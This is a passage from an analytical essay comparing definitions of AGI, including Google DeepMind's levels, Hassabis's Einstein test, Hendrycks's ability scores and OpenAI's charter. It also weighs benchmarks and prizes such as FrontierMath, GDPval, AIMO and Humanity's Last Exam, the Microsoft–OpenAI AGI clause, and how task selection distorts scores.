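They also object to any definition that requires a system to be in use. A machine might be able to do a doctor's job while the law forbids it to practise, so they would judge what a system can do, not how much work it has taken over. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within months. They worry that a test that rewards only profit could encourage harmful ways of making money.

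OpenAI has become vaguer about what AGI means. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but didn't define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the new principles as shifting attention from AGI to questions of power.

### A ladder of levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. A system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard of performance on most cognitive tasks, meaning those that don't require a body.

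| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The percentiles include only people who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the median is much higher than it would be for the whole world.

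In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its competitors at the Emerging level. They thought the Competent level best matched most existing definitions of AGI, including co-author Shane Legg's, which was a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

They placed OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. That placement is debatable, because a system that did better work than the median accountant would already outperform half the profession, and an employer would be unlikely to require 99th-percentile performance before using it.

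The levels also require some ability to learn. Morris and colleagues, citing Chollet, argue that nobody can prepare a system for every possible use, so it must be able to acquire new skills and ask for help when it needs it. They didn't build a test or say what share of tasks is enough, except that it would be very high and probably below 100%.

### Hassabis and Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard than his colleagues' Competent level. He defined AGI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has".

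A year earlier, Hassabis had described how he would test for it, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He would first try the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. Then he would give a few hundred of the world's best experts a month or two to look for an "obvious flaw". This is close to the gap definition, except that the people searching are better qualified and have a deadline. It also has the weakness of Kamradt's observational version, since a flaw that takes three months to find wouldn't count.

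Hassabis would also look for great discoveries. One idea was to give a system everything people had written by 1900 and see whether it could come up with special and general relativity. Another was to ask it to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

By February 2026 he had changed the cutoff date to 1911, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In this "Einstein Test", the system knows only what people knew by then and has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is easier than the original because the system would start with special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905.

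Almost nobody could pass either version, which makes it an odd requirement for human-level intelligence. Hassabis would presumably answer that he is comparing machines with what the human brain has been shown to do, and at least one brain did this. ARC Prize similarly counts a game as within human ability if two testers finish it, although two such testers are much easier to find than someone who can match Einstein.

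A failure would also be hard to interpret. A model trained only on text from before 1911 would have far less to learn from than today's models, so it might fail because it had too little data rather than because it couldn't invent.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard between the general public and the expert. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, the critic who later wrote about GPT-6 Astra, co-wrote the paper.

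Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The psychologists looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treated each group as a sign of an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and count a system that scores 100% as AGI.

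| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a short list of digits | 2% | 4% |
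| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a user's corrections later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong with a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task but no fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two examiners might give the same system different scores.

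Hendrycks and colleagues describe their standard as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". They test what one educated person can often do, not the combined knowledge of educated people, and they do not claim to predict which jobs a system could take over.

When scores are added up, strong results can still hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. GPT-4 had full marks on four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero on culture. Its ordinary average is 80, but its geometric mean is 6.3. A zero would make the whole product zero, so the calculation must replace it with a tiny number. GPT-5 scored 50 on culture, which raised its geometric mean to 87.1.

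A strict geometric mean of the ten ability scores would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. That seems too harsh for comparing models, but it matches how Hendrycks and colleagues treat AGI, since a system can't reach 100% if any ability is missing.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own "cognitive framework" for measuring progress towards AGI, according to *Google just rewrote the rules for AGI*.

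### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs it and keeps the problems secret. The hardest part, Tier 4, had 48 problems when GPT-5 Pro was tested in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Models may search the web and run code. The score is the share of problems solved, so the mathematicians who choose the problems determine how hard it is to score well, and most people would probably score zero.

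OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which looks like a serious conflict of interest. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI has (11%). The numbers are small, but they give no sign that OpenAI's access helped.

OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. FrontierMath's hardest tier is therefore saturated, like ARC-AGI-3.

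### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) is closer to OpenAI's charter. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy.

According to Epoch AI, the test has 1,320 tasks, each of which requires a piece of work such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert in the field ranks two unlabelled answers to each task, one by a model and one by a human professional. Skilled people therefore set the standard and judge whether the model has met it.

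The tasks come from well-paid occupations that people carry out mainly on computers. A high score is little evidence of ability in other work, such as plumbing. It also measures only part of the jobs it covers, since an accountant also has to deal with clients and remember what clients said last month.

By 2026 the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with professionals. It is tempting to treat anything above 50% as better than a person, but ties complicate this. If a share t of comparisons end in ties, two equally good workers each win (1 − t)/2 of the time. Each therefore wins or ties

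(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

of the time. With 20% ties, equal workers would both score 60%. A score of 74% beats that standard as long as ties make up less than 48% of the comparisons, so the best model was probably ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

Later results are less useful for comparing machines with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models with Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. Opus's 36-point lead over Fable means it should win about 55% of their comparisons, but the ratings don't measure how often either model would beat a professional such as an accountant.

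### Four differences

| Definition | Whom is the machine compared with? | Can a strength make up for a weakness? | Learning or finished skill? | What would refute a claim of AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap definition | Ordinary people, as a group | No | Learning, in ARC Prize's tests | One human-easy task the machine fails |
| OpenAI's charter | People who do the work | Yes, within "most" work | Finished skill | Evidence that people still do half the work better |
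| Levels of AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | Partly, since some failures don't matter | Both | Tasks people can typically do and the machine can't |
| Hassabis | The human brain at its best | No | Both | An obvious flaw, or no great discoveries |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | In the score, but not at 100% | Mostly finished skill | Any missing ability on the list |

The charter's definition allows the most weakness. A machine could be useless at nearly half of all economically valuable work and still qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues limit how much a strength can help by capping each ability at 10% of the total score, so a system better than any mathematician in history would score no higher in mathematics than one as good as an educated adult.

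The charter's definition is also the only one of the five that doesn't require learning, so the veteran in the driving example would easily satisfy it. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept much of what the veteran can do, but they also test whether a system can store new information and work out new rules.

Morris and colleagues nearly agree with ARC Prize on what counts as a refutation. They write that a critic can show a system has not reached a level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. By that standard, some of ARC Prize's evidence might not count. Visitors finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games in ARC-AGI-3, so these may not be games that people can typically finish. Morris and colleagues would also ignore failures so unusual that they are "practically irrelevant", while the gap definition counts even an unusual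 failure if people find the task easy.

### Two proofs and a set of games

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which no mathematician had managed to solve, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games at which members of the public did better. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on those games, and in November Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

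| Definition | Verdict in July 2026 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap definition | Not AGI, because Sol failed games that people finish | Open: the games no longer show a gap with the best harness, but they cover little |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Undecided |
| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging | Competent is plausible, but nobody has tested enough tasks |
| Hassabis | Not AGI | Not AGI |
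| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not AGI | Probably not AGI, unless long-term memory has improved greatly |

The Riemann proof changed none of these verdicts. It is irrelevant to the gap definition. It counts for very little under the charter, because few people earn a living by proving conjectures, and the system worked with a mathematician, so it wasn't fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues would probably call the proof superhuman performance on one kind of task, which isn't required for the Competent level and wouldn't help a system reach it.

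Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so neither proof could have added to the score. Astra's success at the games could have added at most three points, because the closest ability on their list is on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7% out of 10%.

Hassabis had asked for a machine that comes up with a new conjecture, not one that proves an old one, and Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. That may be why Hassabis, who is looking for discoveries, did not make more of the proof. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October, after Astra and before the Riemann proof, he still expected AGI to take another two to three years. The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched that autumn, likewise introduced itself with the words "As we near AGI".

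September was a turning point only under the gap definition, since Astra was an ordinary upgrade by more general measures. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored six points higher than Sol on a broad index of model abilities, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% to Sol's 65.7%, though it was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

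These last figures come from an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, which also noted that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra included no GDPval score. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch the start of an "AGI era" at a briefing on 3 September, but the company instead advertised a result on a test that ARC Prize had built for a different definition of AGI. A good GDPval score would have been more relevant, though it wouldn't have settled whether Astra met the charter's definition.

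### Useful, dangerous or incomplete

The best argument for expert tests is practical. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares the main families of definitions, acknowledges that if a system does expert-quality work across a wide range of paid jobs, insisting on some further kind of generality looks like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact". Anyone who had judged Sol by its 7.8% would have badly underestimated what it could do for a mathematician.

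The argument is even stronger for danger, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous even if it can't learn an unfamiliar game. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses to become a risk at the Expert level, and the most extreme risks to appear at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels.

But this is a reason to test for dangerous skills directly, not necessarily to define AGI by them. Hassabis wrote in July that frontier models were already causing problems for cybersecurity, though he thought AGI was still years away. He proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable models for cybersecurity and biological threats before release, regardless of what the models were called.

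Expert tests also have a weakness, because the company claiming AGI often chooses the tasks, and a good result is only as general as those tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that this weakness is decisive, and adds that performance definitions have never required a system to face a task its designers didn't anticipate.

That last criticism goes too far. Nobody can train a model on the solution to an open problem, so a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is less likely to come from leaked answers than a high score on any hidden test set. But such proofs are limited as evidence because we hear mainly about the successes. A company that announces one solved conjecture needn't say how many others its model attempted, whereas a score on a 48-problem benchmark reflects every failure.

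ARC Prize argues that tasks people do effortlessly reveal "fundamental gaps" that tests of specialised knowledge miss. For example, a poor score led OpenAI to discover how badly Sol played without its earlier reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a related weakness in GPT-5 using completely different tests, in which it scored zero on storing new memories.

FrontierMath and GDPval would not easily have revealed this, because each problem or piece of work is complete in itself and the model can start afresh every time. A new employee has to remember corrections from one day to the next, and one who always forgot them would be hard to keep on, even if each spreadsheet was good.

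The games may still have made the missing ability seem more important than it was. Once Astra had mastered them, its scores on other tests rose only modestly. The ability to learn an unfamiliar game may contribute little to most professional work, or the other tests, which also consist largely of separate tasks, may not have detected the improvement. Giving Sol and Astra the same job for several weeks, and changing the instructions along the way, would help to distinguish these explanations.

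## What do rewards tied to other definitions pay for?

Comparing two models by giving them the same job for several weeks would be slow, and somebody would have to judge the work. People who offer large rewards for advanced AI have mostly chosen targets that are easier to recognise, such as an olympiad medal or a set amount of profit. Depending on the target, the money can pay for better systems, harder tests, or a decision about what to call a system.

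### A gold medal with the code attached

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is a $10 million fund from the trading firm XTX Markets. Half of it is a grand prize for the first AI to perform as well as a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Under the rules AIMO published in 2024, the system has to do this in a competition AIMO has approved. Winners also have to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

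AIMO has suggested that its prize could be "a new Turing Test", though it doesn't define AGI as winning a gold medal. It points out that IMO gold medallists are 50 times more likely than a typical Cambridge PhD graduate to win a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. Chollet's argument about chess applies here. A medal predicts a student's later work because of how people become good at olympiad problems, and a machine can become good at them in a different way. The team that won AIMO's second contest, for example, trained its model on 540,000 problems.

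Experts have to grade proofs by hand, so AIMO's progress prizes require only final answers, which a computer can mark. Each entry is a program that runs on Kaggle and answers 50 hidden problems. The scores below come from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), an entrant's account.

| Contest | Level of the problems | Top score out of 50 | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Below national olympiads | 29 | $131,072 |
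| 2025 | National olympiads | 34 | $262,144 |
| 2026 | IMO | 46 | About $270,000 |

Team Numina won the first contest, beating 1,160 other teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the second and gave the money to charity. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* says data and techniques from the winning entry went into one of the company's open models, so this prize did influence a product.

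The top score in 2026 was 46, one short of a much bigger award. Deleted User 968128's forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025) gives the reward for reaching 47 as $1,589,248. Nitarach was writing in April, so somebody may have reached 47 later. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) says AIMO awarded more than $2.5 million that year, which is hard to explain unless somebody did reach 47 or the figure includes money that AIMO offered but didn't pay.

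The format encouraged entries like Nitarach's own. It ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, eight times on each problem and chose the answer by vote. Nitarach ran 23 experiments with different prompts and settings, and none reliably beat the original average of 39.3. Switching to a smaller model from the same family lowered the score by eight points.

The best remaining strategy was to submit the same program repeatedly and hope for a high score, though the repeat runs teach nobody any mathematics and little about AI. Nitarach estimated that each run had a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more. Nitarach used 42 submissions, which gives a chance of 1 − 0.944^42, or about 91%, of at least one such score.

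The contest did produce one useful finding. When AIMO's organisers ran gpt-oss-120b repeatedly on the 50 hidden problems, it found the right answer at least once to about 45 of them within 20 attempts, and to about 49 within 100. Entrants who submitted their model's most common answer lost points when a wrong answer came up more often than the right one.

### When closed models won gold first

In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached the IMO's gold threshold by solving five of the six problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Neither company could collect AIMO's $5 million grand prize because neither had published its model. From then on, the prize in effect paid for a public model that could do what these unpublished ones already did.

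Closed models kept improving. A year later, a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, became the first AI to get a perfect IMO score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

An open system also reached gold that summer. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe an NVIDIA system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, where the gold cutoff was 29. Official graders marked its proofs. It earned 28 points by solving four problems completely, and one point on each of the other two put it above the cutoff.

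NVIDIA released the trained models, the training data, the code and the proofs. The release appears to meet AIMO's performance standard and most of its openness requirement, but there is no public report of AIMO paying the grand prize. The most likely obstacle is the requirement to win in an AIMO-approved competition.

The system would also have needed far more computing than AIMO's progress contests allowed. Entrants in 2026 had one graphics processor for five hours. NVIDIA's run used about 4,800 processor-hours on newer hardware, roughly a thousand times as much. However, the system found all the proofs it submitted within the first 1,464 processor-hours.

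AIMO made its conditions stricter in June 2026, when AIMO Prize's *Big news! We launched a new competition* (2026) announced a contest with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs. Entrants may use only three families of models, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, whose developers publish their training data as well as the finished models. This rule excludes the best-performing open models, including gpt-oss-120b. The contest therefore pays for mathematics that outsiders can trace back to a model's training data, even though this means weaker results.

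Whether that is a good use of the money depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The gap looks large in research mathematics. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own work, gave five systems ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and a more elaborate system built on it solved nine. The one system based on a downloadable model, Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none. Companies evidently aren't giving away their best mathematical models, so a prize for open ones pays for something the market doesn't supply. But $5 million is unlikely to persuade a leading company to release its best model.

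### Half a million dollars for questions

Humanity's Last Exam paid people to write a test instead of a program. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director and later the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, got the idea after Elon Musk complained that existing tests were too easy. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, Musk wanted questions that "a world-class expert could do".

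The call for questions went out in September 2024. Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question made it into the exam could become a co-author of the paper. More than 70,000 submissions arrived. Epoch AI reports that the finished exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors and covers more than 100 subjects.

Fewer than one submission in a hundred could earn money, and at least 1,950 of the exam's questions earned their writers nothing. The organisers paid an average of $200 per finished question, which is very little for graduate-level work. Co-authorship was probably the bigger attraction for many academics.

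The organisers first gave each question to several leading models. An exact-answer question passed only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if they did no better than guessing. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds.

This arrangement rewards obscurity and lets mistakes through. If the writer's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes. Only the reviewers can catch the error, and few people are qualified to check a question on a narrow point of biochemistry. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates that experts disagree with about 15% of the answers across all the public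 questions.

Disagreement doesn't always mean the official answer is wrong. But if all the disputed answers were wrong, a system that knew everything would score about 85%, and a higher score would suggest that a system had learned the exam's mistakes.

Leading models scored below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025. Ten months later Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The organisers had chosen questions that the models of late 2024 couldn't answer, which largely explains the low starting scores.

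### Google DeepMind pays for missing tests

Google DeepMind also paid outsiders to write tests, but it began with a list of abilities. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a framework that divides general intelligence into ten of them:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
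- metacognition, meaning knowledge of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse
- problem solving
- social cognition

The list overlaps with the one that Hendrycks and colleagues took from psychological testing, but it has separate categories for metacognition and social cognition, and none for general knowledge.

DeepMind proposes to test a system on hidden tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults, and report where the system falls in the range of human results. This would show how a machine compares with a typical person, which ARC Prize's panels do not.

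The framework came with a Kaggle contest to design tests of the five abilities that DeepMind thought researchers measured worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The two best tests of each ability would win $10,000 apiece, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each, totaling $200,000. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April, and DeepMind promised results on 1 June.

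These sums could not pay for much human testing. The ARC Prize Foundation spent at least $55,000 on attendance fees alone when it studied people playing its games. An entrant hoping for $10,000 had little reason to run even a small version of such a study, and only a month to do it. The contest therefore probably paid for task ideas and left DeepMind to find out how well people do on them.

Little is known about the results. *AI Model Wins $25,000 Prize in DeepMind Kaggle Competition* (2026), a machine-written news summary from July, reports a $25,000 award and complaints about the quality of the entries. It also describes the winner as an AI model, although the entries were tests, so it is poor evidence for the award and the complaints. If the complaints are accurate, they are unsurprising, because judges can tell whether a test is clever much sooner than whether it measures metacognition.

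### Microsoft's rights until AGI

Far more money depended on a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, the companies agreed that it would get commercial rights only to technology that came before AGI. Willison (2026) follows this clause through the companies' announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but too vaguely to enforce easily in court.

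In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had set a financial threshold for AGI in an unpublished 2023 agreement. According to documents that OpenAI had given its investors, AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Even that number would not have settled the matter automatically, because it applied to profits the systems *could* generate, which somebody would have had to forecast. Profit is also a strange measure of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion by selling advertisements next to a mediocre chatbot, while a company with a machine that could do everything people can might make much less if competitors sold something equally good.

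*OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a press article on the arrangement, points out that the clause gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to slow the announcement down. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's announcement of the agreement named no panel members and gave no definition of AGI for them to apply.

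The panel's decision would have had these consequences:

| Right or payment | What would happen if the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | They would end |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | They would end, or end in 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | They would continue until 2032, including for models built after AGI |

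Microsoft had thus protected what it probably valued most, but a large sum still depended on the verdict. Press reports, including *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, put OpenAI's payments at 20% of its revenue. At that rate, OpenAI owed $2 billion on every $10 billion in sales, and a favourable verdict would have saved it the full $2 billion.

The panel could only respond to a declaration by OpenAI, so OpenAI also controlled the timing. The Decoder concluded that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. It noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before signing a deal that relied on the term.

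The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 Microsoft published a joint statement in which the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive.

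OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the technology site The Verge both took that phrase to mean the clause was dead. This is the natural reading, since none of the announced terms depend on AGI any more. OpenAI didn't publish the limit on its payments, but Particle News, which collects other outlets' reports, puts it at $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, the payments would reach that limit after OpenAI had taken in $190 billion.

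The change came five months before OpenAI's president called GPT-6 Astra the start of an "AGI era". Under the October agreement, people would have asked whether that counted as a declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would have had a financial incentive, worth billions of dollars, to say no. By September the phrase had no apparent effect on what either company owed the other, so OpenAI could use it in marketing without calling in a panel.

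### Who checks, and what they stand to gain

| Reward | Who can enter | How success is checked | Judge's interest | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, for the ARC-AGI-3 games | Anyone who will publish their code | Automatically, on hidden games | The Foundation's reputation depends on its tests | Open systems |
| AIMO grand prize | Anyone who will publish code, data and parameters | Experts grade proofs | Little to gain from any particular winner | Open systems |
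| Humanity's Last Exam | Anyone with a question that models fail | Models, then two rounds of expert review | The organisers want a hard exam | Test questions |
| Google DeepMind's contest | Anyone who can design a test | Judges compare the entries | DeepMind's own models may face the tests | Tests |
| Microsoft–OpenAI clause (2025 version) | OpenAI | An expert panel, after OpenAI declares AGI | The panel was to be independent, but both companies had billions at stake | A legal declaration |

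Automatic marking is cheap, but preparing for it costs money. ARC Prize can score a program without paying anyone to read its answers because it has already paid hundreds of people to show that the games can be finished. AIMO's progress contests are cheaper still because an olympiad problem with a numerical answer doesn't have to be tested on ordinary people first.

Grading proofs is harder to automate. NVIDIA's system used its own models to grade its work at the 2026 IMO, and they gave it about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30. A separate panel of models made the same mistake on the same two problems. Two points would not have changed the medal that year, but with $5 million depending on a one-point margin, AIMO would be unwise to stop using human graders.

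Errors in the official answers are easier to catch when the tasks are easy for people. If the official solution to a coloured-grid puzzle is wrong, testers will keep arriving at a different answer, and the designer will notice. FutureHouse had to search the scientific literature to question the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. A prize for tasks that people find easy can therefore use members of the public to check its answers, while a prize for expert tasks has to find more experts.

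Some people compete for both kinds of reward. Yi-Chia Chen, who won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest, had already won two AIMO side prizes that year, MathCorpus and ProofPilot. Entrants in both competitions need to get the most out of a downloadable model on limited hardware, a skill that helps whether the hidden tasks are games or olympiad problems.

The organisers also choose their tasks in a similar way, by looking for ones that AI systems fail. Rute (2024), in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, recorded that AIMO promised "AI hard" problems when it announced its second contest. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that the models of the day could answer, and ARC Prize rebuilds its tests around what the newest systems still can't do. Selecting tasks this way affects what a later success can prove. ARC Prize also requires that ordinary people can do the tasks, while the exam's writers only had to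 convince a few specialist reviewers that their answers were right.

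## Is running out of human-easy tasks good evidence of AGI?

If designers look for tasks that machines fail, machines will do badly on the resulting tests. The forum writer momom2 accused the ARC Prize Foundation of p-hacking its scoring formula. That charge applies better to the choice of tasks, because designers can choose tasks on which even a very capable machine scores zero.

### What a score of zero leaves out

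Suppose designers write 1,000 human-easy tasks and a model solves 900 of them. If the designers discard those 900 and publish the other 100 as a test, the model scores 0%, even though it can do 90% of the tasks they wrote. The score shows that a gap exists but doesn't measure its size.

Progress on such a test also looks faster than it is. If a later model solves a share s of the 100 published tasks and can still do the 900 old ones, it solves 0.9 + 0.1s of the original collection.

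| Model (invented numbers) | Score on the test | Share of all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 90% |
| Its successor | 50% | 95% |
| The one after that | 90% | 99% |

Press reports would say that the successor had jumped from 0% to 50%. On the original collection it improved by five points.

Luck can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) twice gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a demanding set of exercises on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model passed on 185 puzzles in the first run and 188 in the second, but on only 146 in both. If somebody had kept the 215 puzzles it failed in the first run as a new test, GPT-5.4 would have passed 42 of them, or about 20%, in the second run without getting any better.

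If designers also discard the tasks that people fail, their test can show a large gap between people and a machine that solve equally many tasks overall. Suppose people and a machine each solve 80% of 1,000 tasks, and their successes are independent. Both solve 640 tasks, only people solve 160, only the machine solves another 160, and neither solves the last 40. On a test made from the 160 tasks that only people solve, people score 100% and the machine scores 0%. A test made from the 160 tasks that only the machine solves would reverse those scores.

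None of this affects the gap definition, which depends only on whether tasks like those 160 exist. But the Foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that it wants its official leaderboard to show the public how close the leading models are to human-level general intelligence, and a score on specially chosen tasks can't show that.

The real ARC-AGI tests are fairly far from the extreme case. In the first contest, brute-force programs together solved 49% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles, which would have been unlikely if Chollet had kept only puzzles that such programs failed.

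ARC-AGI-2 involved more filtering. Chollet and colleagues record in the test's changelog that they removed from the evaluation sets every task a program had solved in the 2020 contest. They then designed new tasks around weaknesses they had found in AI reasoning systems, such as trouble applying several rules at once. This is less drastic than running the newest model and keeping only the tasks it fails, but it also lowers AI systems' scores.

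For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation had a program press keys at random and aimed to reject any level that the program won more than once in 10,000 tries. The Foundation was more lenient with opening levels, and random play wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 tries. It also released preview games and watched how early AI agents played them before settling the design. Humanity's Last Exam went much further, since its organisers rejected every exact-answer question that models at the time could answer.

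Selection therefore explains part of the low launch scores, probably more for ARC-AGI-2 than for the games. Even the weaker conclusion that a low score shows a gap needs some care, because OpenAI traced part of its model's failure on the games to the harness.

### A target that moves

Pamela McCorduck complained that critics explain away each achievement of a computer, and her complaint applies to the gap definition too. Each time machines master one of the Foundation's tests, the Foundation builds another, so perhaps no machine could ever qualify.

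The Foundation replies that the gap by definition keeps changing. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues argue that a good benchmark team therefore has to keep adapting its tests as the technology improves.

This is a sound defence of replacing tests. An inspector who moves on to a bridge's next joint after one holds hasn't changed what counts as a safe bridge. The dates also support it. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, when the best contest entry had scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-1, and three years before o3 did well on it.

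The harder question is whether "easy for people" has moved as well.

| Test | Typical time for people | Average person's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 30 seconds per puzzle, by the Foundation's estimate | 64% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2.2 minutes per solved test grid | 60–75% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 8.1 minutes per finished game | 42% (public games) |

The times aren't strictly comparable, because a game has several levels and a puzzle usually has one test grid. The workers who produced the 64% figure also took far longer than 30 seconds. But the games are clearly harder for people than the early puzzles were.

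Some of this was deliberate. Chollet and colleagues listed it as a fault of ARC-AGI-1 that people at the top of the intelligence range could solve over 97% of it "without much effort", so it could not capture the full range of human ability. That is not a fault in a test of human-easy tasks, and a test designed to separate clever people from very clever people measures something else.

The wording shifted in the same direction between 2024 and 2026, from tasks that regular people find easy to any skill a human can acquire.

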